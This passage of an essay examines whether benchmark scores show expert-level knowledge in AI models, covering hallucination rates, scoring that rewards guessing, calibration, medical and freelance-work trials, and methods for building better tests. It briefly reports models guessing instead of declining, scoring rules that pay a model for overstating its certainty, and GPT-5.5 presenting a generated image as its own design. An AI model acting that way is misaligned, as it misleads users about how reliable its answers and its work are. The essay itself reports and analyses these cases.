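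Models take the test without web access and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each answer. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, a fuel, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and admitting uncertainty counts as not attempting the question.

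When the test appeared in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Artificial Analysis has since cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy, and has corrected faulty ones. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79%. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the revision slightly lowered models' overall results on average, so it can't explain the 40-point rise.

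Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on leading models to make sure the test was hard, so the questions are not a random sample of what professionals know. A score of 79% therefore doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5.2 knows 79% of the facts in these fields. The best model also depends on the subject. In the 2025 results, three companies each had a model that ranked first in at least one of the six fields.

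### Rare and hidden facts

Models recall a fact more reliably if many of their training documents mention it. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) by counting the training documents relevant to each question in a trivia test. BLOOM, a large open model, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

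A model that doesn't recall which artery supplies a gland might work it out from other anatomy it knows, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues link errors on such facts to how often the facts appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear only once, they expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to decline such questions, but not to infer the missing dates.

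Models can also fail to state facts that they have stored. *Inside-Out* (2025), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, looks for this "hidden" knowledge. It pairs right answers to a question with wrong ones and defines a model's knowledge of the question as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. It uses two kinds of score. The external score uses what anyone can observe, such as the probability the model gives to each answer. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect correct answers from the activity inside the network.

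In three small open models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40% on average. In some cases, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A short-answer test would count such a fact as unknown.

Whether that is unfair to the model depends on what counts as knowing. People often recognise a name that they couldn't recall, and ranking answers is closer to recognition. A user can't benefit from an answer that never appears, so recall is the better measure of how useful a model is now. Hidden knowledge matters more to developers, who might find ways to bring it out. The result comes from models far smaller than today's best, and the gap could be quite different in those.

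### What a hallucination rate means

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers. The net score, by contrast, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

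Claude Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers must have been wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get 790 right and 120 wrong, and the other 90 would be declined or partially correct. Its hallucination rate is therefore

120 / (120 + 90) ≈ 57%

Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%. Even if the model declined all 90 of the remaining questions, only 120 of its 910 answers, or 13%, would be wrong, so the rate does not mean that more than half of its answers are false.

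*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* mistakenly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, but under that definition the model's right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total.

The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with two invented models on 1,000 questions.

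| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 67 |
| Cautious model | 400 | 24 | 576 | 4% | 38 |
| Model that always answers | 790 | 210 | 0 | 100% | 58 |

The cautious model has by far the lowest hallucination rate, although it recalls only about half as many facts as Claude. On the real test, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rates in December 2026, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B was third, at 8%. Its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion adjustable numbers. A model that small can't store nearly as many facts as the leading models, so it presumably got its low rate by declining to answer most questions.

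The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 500 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines 380. Its hallucination rate is 24%. If it then learns the answers to 290 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 57%, even though it still gives 120 wrong answers. Its results are then the same as those of Claude Fable 5.2 in the table.

This affects Artificial Analysis's main index, in which accuracy is worth 10 points and the absence of hallucinations 5. With the approximate results in the table, Claude Fable 5.2 would earn

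10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 120/210) ≈ 10.04

If it learned ten of the answers it had declined to give, it would earn

10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 120/200) = 10.00

Learning more would slightly lower the model's score. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because each new right answer adds to it and each new wrong answer subtracts from it.

### Why exams reward guessing

Ordinary exam marking gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues argue that because most benchmarks use this scheme, developers who try to raise scores end up with models that guess.

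OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A smaller version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for mistakes. Let *t* be the confidence that a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

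*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. Under ordinary marking, its expected score would be 0.6 points.

The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 point for a mistake, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. That may suit someone settling a bet, but a pharmacist checking a dose needs a much higher threshold. The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. With *t* at 0.9, each mistake subtracts 9 points, so on the 1,000 questions in the table Claude Fable 5.2 would score −290 and the cautious model 184. This comparison is a little unfair to Claude, which might decline more often if the instructions stated the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want exams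 to state the threshold in the instructions. Models taking AA-Omniscience are told that declining is better than being wrong, but not how much better.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge another weakness: a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of the 36 they tested. No real model came close to this, as even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions.

Scoring can also account for a model's confidence. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a score from 0 to 100 for a set of tests that includes multiple-choice versions of AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, both with an option to decline. Right answers score above 50 and wrong answers below 50, and the more confident the model is, the further its score is from 50.

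Whether a rule like this rewards honesty depends on its formula. Suppose a right answer given with confidence *p* scores 50 + 50*p*, and a wrong one scores 50 − 50*p*. A model that is 60% sure can expect 56 points if it says so, but 60 if it claims to be certain. If the scores are instead 100 − 50(1 − *p*)² and 50 − 50*p*², the model can expect 68 points for reporting 60% and still only 60 for claiming certainty.

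### Do experts know their limits better?

A person or model is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. A model that gets half its answers right and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

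Experts vary a great deal in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain very closely matched how often it rained. Doctors did much worse in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, a 2013 study in which Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 physicians to diagnose two easier and two harder cases from written descriptions. The physicians were right 55% of the time on the easier cases and about 6% on the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

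Feedback may matter more than expertise for judging how likely you are to be right. Forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient. The same could be true of models. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4's confidence in its MMLU answers closely matched its accuracy after it learned to predict text, but less closely after OpenAI trained it further to behave as an assistant.

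*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that models were poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam is a harsh test of calibration because its questions were filtered for difficulty. To learn whether experts or models judge their own limits better, researchers would need to ask both how confident they are in their answers to the same questions, without choosing questions because either group had failed them.

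### Does looking something up count as knowing it?

AA-Omniscience and Artificial Analysis's version of HLE-Diamond don't allow web search, but many people use models that have it. The official ranking for Humanity's Last Exam also excludes tools, according to *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, a separate ranking that the video-call company Zoom set up for systems that use them. Scores on the two rankings therefore can't be compared.

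In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person can already believe something they have to look up, although in everyday speech someone who has to look up a date doesn't know it. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it as others rely on memory. They argued that he believes what is written there even before he opens it. But Otto always carries the notebook, trusts it automatically, and accepted its contents when he wrote them down. A model that searches the web finds pages it may never have encountered and has to judge whether they are reliable, so it is more like a person using a library.

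Searching well also takes knowledge. On GPQA, skilled non-experts scored only a little better than guessing, even with web access. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing.

A model also has to recognize when it needs to search. Suppose the first two models in the table on hallucination rates look up every question they would otherwise decline, and find the right answer 90% of the time. If Claude declined all 90 of its remaining questions, it would gain 81 right answers, for a total of 871. The cautious model would gain 518, for a total of 918. It would finish ahead despite recalling about half as many answers, because Claude would not look up the 120 questions it got wrong. However, the cautious model would need more than six times as many searches.

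Testing a model without tools is the right way to find out what it has stored. When deciding whether to ask a model or a specialist, it is fairer to test both with the sources they normally use. Lawyers look up statutes and doctors look up doses, and nobody takes this as a sign that they don't know their field.

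## Do exam scores predict performance in expert work?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested models on exam questions, on hospital records and with people who needed advice. In other fields, most of the evidence comes from tests that consist of professional tasks.

### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the UK judged medical scenarios. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios. In one, described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally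 would, which for most was a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports the average results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did at least as well as the people using models. Participants who used a search engine identified the condition more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Mahdi considers the difference between the groups statistically meaningful.

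In these conversations, people often didn't know what to tell the model, small changes in wording changed its advice, and its replies mixed good and bad suggestions that people couldn't tell apart. For example, two participants gave GPT-4o symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get help immediately. The other wrote "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and advised resting in a dark room.

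Mahdi's explanation is that the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them. This fits the first row of the table better than the second, because even with the full scenario, the models chose the right action only 56% of the time. A participant who described everything perfectly and followed the advice would still often have made the wrong choice.

A doctor's skills also include getting information from patients. A doctor who hears about a terrible headache will ask how quickly it came on. An exam question usually supplies that detail, so it can't test whether the candidate would have asked.

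The trial doesn't show how far the models fell short of doctors, because no group consulted a doctor. The participants also described symptoms they didn't have, which may have made their descriptions worse. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

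### Exam questions and hospital records

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared exam questions with real patients' records, without involving a user. They took questions from MedQA, a dataset drawn from the US medical licensing exams, and kept those whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found ten notes from a large hospital system in which the doctor's assessment and plan included that drug or diagnosis. If exam questions are a good guide to practice, a model that answers a question correctly should usually do well on the matching patients.

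In the table, the first three columns of figures come from the study. The last can be calculated from them, because a model's accuracy on all the real cases is a weighted average of its accuracy after right and wrong exam answers. Llama 3, for example, got 54% of the exam questions right, so

0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 + 0.46 × *w*

which gives *w*, its accuracy on cases that matched questions it got wrong, as about 0.39.

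| Model | Exam questions | Real cases | Real cases after a right exam answer | Real cases after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

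Exam scores were a poor predictor of which model would do best on real patient cases. Llama 3 ranked second to last on the exam and first on the real cases. Alaa and colleagues call the overall correlation modest, but across these seven models it is about −0.06, effectively zero. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which could make it look less knowledgeable than it was. Without GPT-4, the correlation is still only about 0.18. Six or seven models are too few to estimate the correlation well.

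Individual exam answers were more informative than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They found that models were little more accurate on real cases that matched a right exam answer than on all the real cases. But the full set includes those matching cases, which shrinks the difference. Four of the models scored 27 to 36 points higher on cases that matched a right exam answer than on cases that matched a wrong one. This may reflect better knowledge of those particular drugs and diseases, or they may have been easier to recognise in both settings.

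All seven models did worse on the real cases, but not necessarily because they lacked medical knowledge. Unlike the exam questions, the notes had no answer options and included many more medical details, a lot of them irrelevant to the decision. Alaa and colleagues also acknowledge that matching patients by the correct exam answer may not produce similar cases. The study therefore gives better evidence that exam scores are a poor way to choose among these older models than it gives about how often a model would be wrong in a clinic.

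### Tests made of professional tasks

For most professions, nobody has matched exam questions with records of real work in this way. Instead, researchers collect examples of the work and ask models to do it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind that OpenAI built. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, excluding any in which less than 60% of the work was digital, for a total of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, with the files needed to do them. A task took an expert seven hours on average.

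For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess which work was the model's, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

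The model was more than 2.4 points short of equality, because ties count in its favour. If 10% of comparisons between two equally good workers end in a tie, each will match or beat the other 55% of the time.

The same autumn, the best AI agent on another test of paid work, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six of 240. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are models that can use software and work through many steps, on projects that people had already completed. The researchers bought these projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agents received the client's instructions and files, and three people then judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as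 good as the freelancer's.

The two tests overlap less than their descriptions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web research, which AI models already did fairly well. Many projects in their own test require drawings, videos or 3D models. GDPval also gives the AI model all the information it needs in advance, and leaves out tasks that require specialised company software, contact with other people or much tacit knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave AI models less context, the models' work got worse.

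Scores on the freelance projects have since risen quickly. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But the newer models also worked under better conditions, with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised their work before they submitted it. Their spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The limit in the original tests was $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Some of the rise may come from better tools and larger budgets rather than better models.

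Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of work, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from designing parts in engineering software to analysing brain scans. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in June 2026 with more than 300 industry specialists. Antipov (2026) reports in *Учёные создали тест из 1490 рабочих задач для ИИ* that GPT-5.5 came first at launch with 24.0% and Fable 5 came third with 22.0%. Most models scored zero on the hardest tier.

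Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by the size of economic sectors or from a government list of occupations. They would rather test the fields where advanced models could have the most impact, such as chip design and biology, and they built a competing test that leaves out government and real estate. Their approach makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but a broad sample of occupations is better for judging whether a model is as good as experts in general.

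### Do low scores mean that models lack knowledge?

A model may fail an exam question because it doesn't know the answer, but it may fail to deliver a finished building plan because it has trouble with the software, even if it knows a lot about buildings.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in the freelance work into overlapping categories. Of the agents' submissions, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or otherwise unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, for example showing a house that changed shape between pictures. One agent produced an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Faults other than poor quality have little to do with knowledge of the field. Poor quality may sometimes reflect a lack of knowledge, but that category also includes childlike drawings by models that could presumably have described a good drawing well.

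Part of the problem is that models have difficulty checking visual work. In one example from the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and show it in a realistic picture. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator instead of from its own 3D model, which was crude. An AI judge that can't operate the design software would probably miss this. An automated judge that the Center tried passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did.

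GDPval's results also suggest that some failures are easy to fix. GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of bad formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues raised its success rate by five points just by telling it to check its work more carefully, an instruction that added no knowledge of the professions in the test.

The length of a task seems to matter less than one might expect. Models did no worse on the freelance projects that had taken people longer. They still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they could do some programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

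Strict grading probably lowers the scores a good deal. Suppose a project has ten parts, and a model does each one acceptably 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole project acceptably only about 11% of the time:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A client who needs a finished building plan is right to use the strict standard, but the 11% would be a poor estimate of how much the model knows about architecture.

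The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own employees' work. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Yet Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch tested six models, including the newer two in that title, none met the standard it expects of employees. A model that can do two-thirds of a job may have most of an employee's knowledge but still be unable to replace the employee.

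None of these tests measures how much of the gap comes from missing knowledge. One way to find out would be to have experienced professionals operate the software while following only the model's instructions. If their work were good enough, the model's main weakness would be tool use.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI research, uses much the same idea. It is meant to measure how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, separately from how well they write code. The model being tested proposes each experiment, and a second model, the same one in every run, programs it, runs it and reports the results. The model being tested then decides what to try next.

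Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the subject beforehand. At least two experts then attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions as the models, without AI help in choosing experiments. The models were compared with the best human attempt on each task, which is a higher standard than an average expert's performance.

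The main score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the model's score is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average of the 20 models, at 2.3. At that rate, it would take about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in the full 40 hours. The average is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's.

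The experts were still better in some respects. The best of them measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model solutions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' solutions had one either, so the result is weak evidence about whether models are less inventive than people.

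These tasks suited models because they came with a clear measure of progress and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the measure on four tasks, the score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be confident that the drop was real, and the experts, who did not try the harder version, might also have done worse on it. Still, much real research begins without a reliable way to tell whether it is working.

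TasteVal is good evidence that the best models can match or exceed experienced researchers at one kind of expert judgement. It also makes a general lack of expertise a less likely explanation for the low scores on freelance projects. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because AI research and architecture require very different knowledge.

### Problems without an answer key

An exam can't show that a model knows more than the people who wrote its answer key. Models have now done more in mathematics than any such exam could show.

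In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI published the proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

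No examiner could have put this proof in an answer key, because nobody had it yet. Even on a very hard exam such as FrontierMath, a mathematician who could solve the exam's problems but nothing harder could get the same score as one who could also prove the conjecture.

The proof is also direct evidence of what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, because proving new theorems is a large part of a mathematician's work. Anyone who proved the local smoothing conjecture on their own would count as an expert in that area of mathematics, whatever their exam results.

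A famous proof doesn't show how often a model succeeds, because companies can choose which results to announce and a list of solved problems leaves out failed attempts. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to choose a set of open problems in advance and report every result.

### Do models with higher scores do better work?

Exam scores could still be useful for comparing models even if they don't show which ones can do a professional's job. Jaffe and Sherburn compared their TasteVal results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Models with a higher index generally chose experiments better, and the relationship was close. Before December 2025, a 10-point rise in the index went with about a 1.6-fold improvement in TasteVal's main score, and afterwards with about a 4.5-fold one. Predictions based on the earlier pattern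 would have badly underestimated the newer models. Here too, some of the relationship may exist only because newer models are better at both.

The index also had some success predicting results on Epoch's own work tasks. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on both the index and the tasks. But among models released closer together, the kind of work can matter more than a general score. Fable 5 completed more than twice as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on Agents' Last Exam. Two tests of professional work can therefore rank the same models differently, and no single exam score could predict both rankings.

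Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can rise faster than models' usefulness at work. Benchmark makers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Real work also involves finding background information and using the right tools, which exam questions rarely require.

Exam scores best predict performance on work that resembles an exam, where the question contains all the necessary information and the answer can be written down and checked. They overstate what a model can do when the job includes drawing information out of people, using unfamiliar software or getting every part right, and understate it when the work goes beyond what the examiners know. A model could therefore prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades and still fail to produce a floor plan that a client would pay for.

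## How could expert-level knowledge be measured better?

Developers of human exams have long had remedies, such as sampling questions at random and testing each one before use, for many of the faults in exam benchmarks. AI researchers have been slow to adopt these methods.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers build benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches and an AI model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, then answered 21 questions about each.

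| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were meant to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence that they measured it | 53% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32% |
| Chose at least some questions at random | 17% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests | 16% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. About 39% relied at least partly on material that was easy to get, as MMLU did. Using such material can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on its questions may not show how it handles larger numbers.

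The percentages are approximate. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define what they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for leaks, use statistics, analyse models' errors, and justify the claim that the test measures what it should. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues quote an academic who described this advice as "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

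### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest starting with the claim that someone wants to make and then asking what evidence it needs. The further the claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. "This model knows medicine as well as a physician" could mean at least three things:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It answers this exam's questions as accurately as physicians | Scores for both on a representative sample of the questions |
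| It chooses treatments for real patients as well as physicians | A direct comparison on patients' cases, or proof that exam scores predict the result |
| It has as much medical knowledge as a physician | Agreement among several different measures of medical knowledge, and evidence that they don't mainly reflect something else, such as skill at exams |

The first claim is about something testers can observe directly. They need to check that the questions cover the subject (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings, such as when the questions have no answer options (external validity).

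The second claim is also about something observable, but the exam doesn't measure it. An exam score can support the claim only if exam scores predict the quality of treatment decisions, which is called criterion validity. Among the seven older models that Alaa and colleagues tested, exam scores hardly predicted performance on real cases.

The third claim is about a construct, so it also needs construct validity, which is the hardest kind to establish. Salaudeen and colleagues would ask about each of the three claims what happens when people act on it (consequential validity). They want stronger evidence, including independent replication, when a mistake could harm a patient than when it could only spoil a game.

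The framework helps people notice when a claim goes beyond its evidence, but it doesn't define exactly how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of GPQA-based claims subjective.

### Checking each question

Some faults are visible only in the results for individual questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish every model's answer to every question, as their OpenEval collection does for 64 benchmarks (*Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, 2026).

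Checking whether models that do well on the rest of a test also do well on a given question can help find flawed questions. Jiang and colleagues found MMLU questions that models with higher overall scores were more likely to get wrong, which can indicate a wrong official answer or an ambiguous question. MMLU-Pro had far fewer such questions, but some remained even after expert review. The check can't replace experts, because strong models may share a misconception that weaker ones lack. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar work by Land and Bikel, who use item response theory to find likely errors in answer keys.

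Results on individual questions can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,000 logic puzzles that gave statements such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asked what Emily fears. The puzzles fell into three statistical groups that largely matched the puzzles' answers, such as "mouse" or "wolf". Models' scores therefore seem to have depended partly on which animals the models tended to name, not only on logic.

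Publishing the questions makes leaks more likely. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between a test's owners and everyone else, and that open data help researchers detect leaks. As a compromise, testers could publish each model's mark on each question immediately, but publish the text of the questions only after retiring them. Outsiders could then find suspicious questions early, although they would have to wait for the text to see what was wrong with them.

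### Designing a better test

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether a model has as much medical knowledge as its doctors. It could start with the narrower claim that the model, without looking anything up, answers questions in each of ten specialties as accurately as specialists in that field.

The designers then list the specialties and the levels of knowledge within each, such as what every doctor should know and what only specialists know. Any list is partly arbitrary, so they should publish it with the weights.

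The designers also need a large pool of questions for each part of the plan, from which they choose at random. One source could be the questions that doctors sent to specialists over the past year, with anything that identifies patients removed. Nobody would have selected these questions on the basis that models failed them. The designers should keep the questions that are easy for models, because specialist knowledge includes easy material too.

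The model and the specialists answer in their own words. Two experts grade each answer without knowing who wrote it, and a third decides when they disagree.

Keeping the questions private protects the test from leaks, but a company usually runs its model on its own computers, so it could see the questions during testing. A neutral organisation could avoid this by running the model itself. According to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme of this kind, in which developers can submit models for testing on hidden data. The first tasks involve quantum devices, genomics and video, and NIST warns that the results may not carry over to other tasks.

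Specialists answer questions in their own field under the same conditions as the model, with the same time limit and no reference books. The instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer, so the specialists and the model can decide when to decline to answer. The report gives the model's and the specialists' scores in each specialty, each with a margin of error.

### How many questions does it take?

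Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the margin of error. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a model that scores 85% on 100 questions, this is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.07

The result is therefore 85%, plus or minus 7 points. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the testers need

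1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15/0.02² ≈ 1,225 questions

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this simple formula is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A common alternative, the Wilson interval, gives about 77% to 91% for the 100-question test instead of 78% to 92%. The difference hardly matters here, but it grows for smaller tests and for scores near 100%.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If ten questions are about the same patient, a model may get all ten wrong because of one mistake about the case. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the estimated error on one reading test. A test with three times the error needs nine times as many questions for the same precision.

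NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of the second have a wider margin of error because a different selection of questions might have given a different result. A claim about a model's medical knowledge needs the wider margin because it extends beyond the questions asked. Asking the same 100 questions repeatedly shows how consistent the model is, but doesn't test any more of its medical knowledge.

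Comparing the model with a specialist adds uncertainty. If each scores about 85% on a different set of 100 questions, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 10 points. If they answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 7 points. The actual correlation may be lower. NIST tested 22 models on GPQA Diamond and found that the difficulty levels assigned by question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. Testers also need several specialists in each field, because one cardiologist may know much more than another.

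Testing more subjects multiplies these costs. The table uses 57 subjects, as in MMLU, with an assumed score of 85% in each. It also uses an assumed three hours of experts' time per question, at $100 an hour, for writing, checking, answering and grading. This cost per question is invented, but it gives a sense of scale.

| Margin per subject | Questions per subject | Total questions | Total cost |
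|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 100 | 5,700 | $1.7 million |
| 5 points | 196 | 11,172 | $3.4 million |
| 3 points | 545 | 31,065 | $9.3 million |
| 2 points | 1,225 | 69,825 | $20.9 million |

At about $300 per question, the $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam would buy about 1,670 questions. That is enough to measure one subject to within 2 points, or 57 subjects to within about 13 points each.

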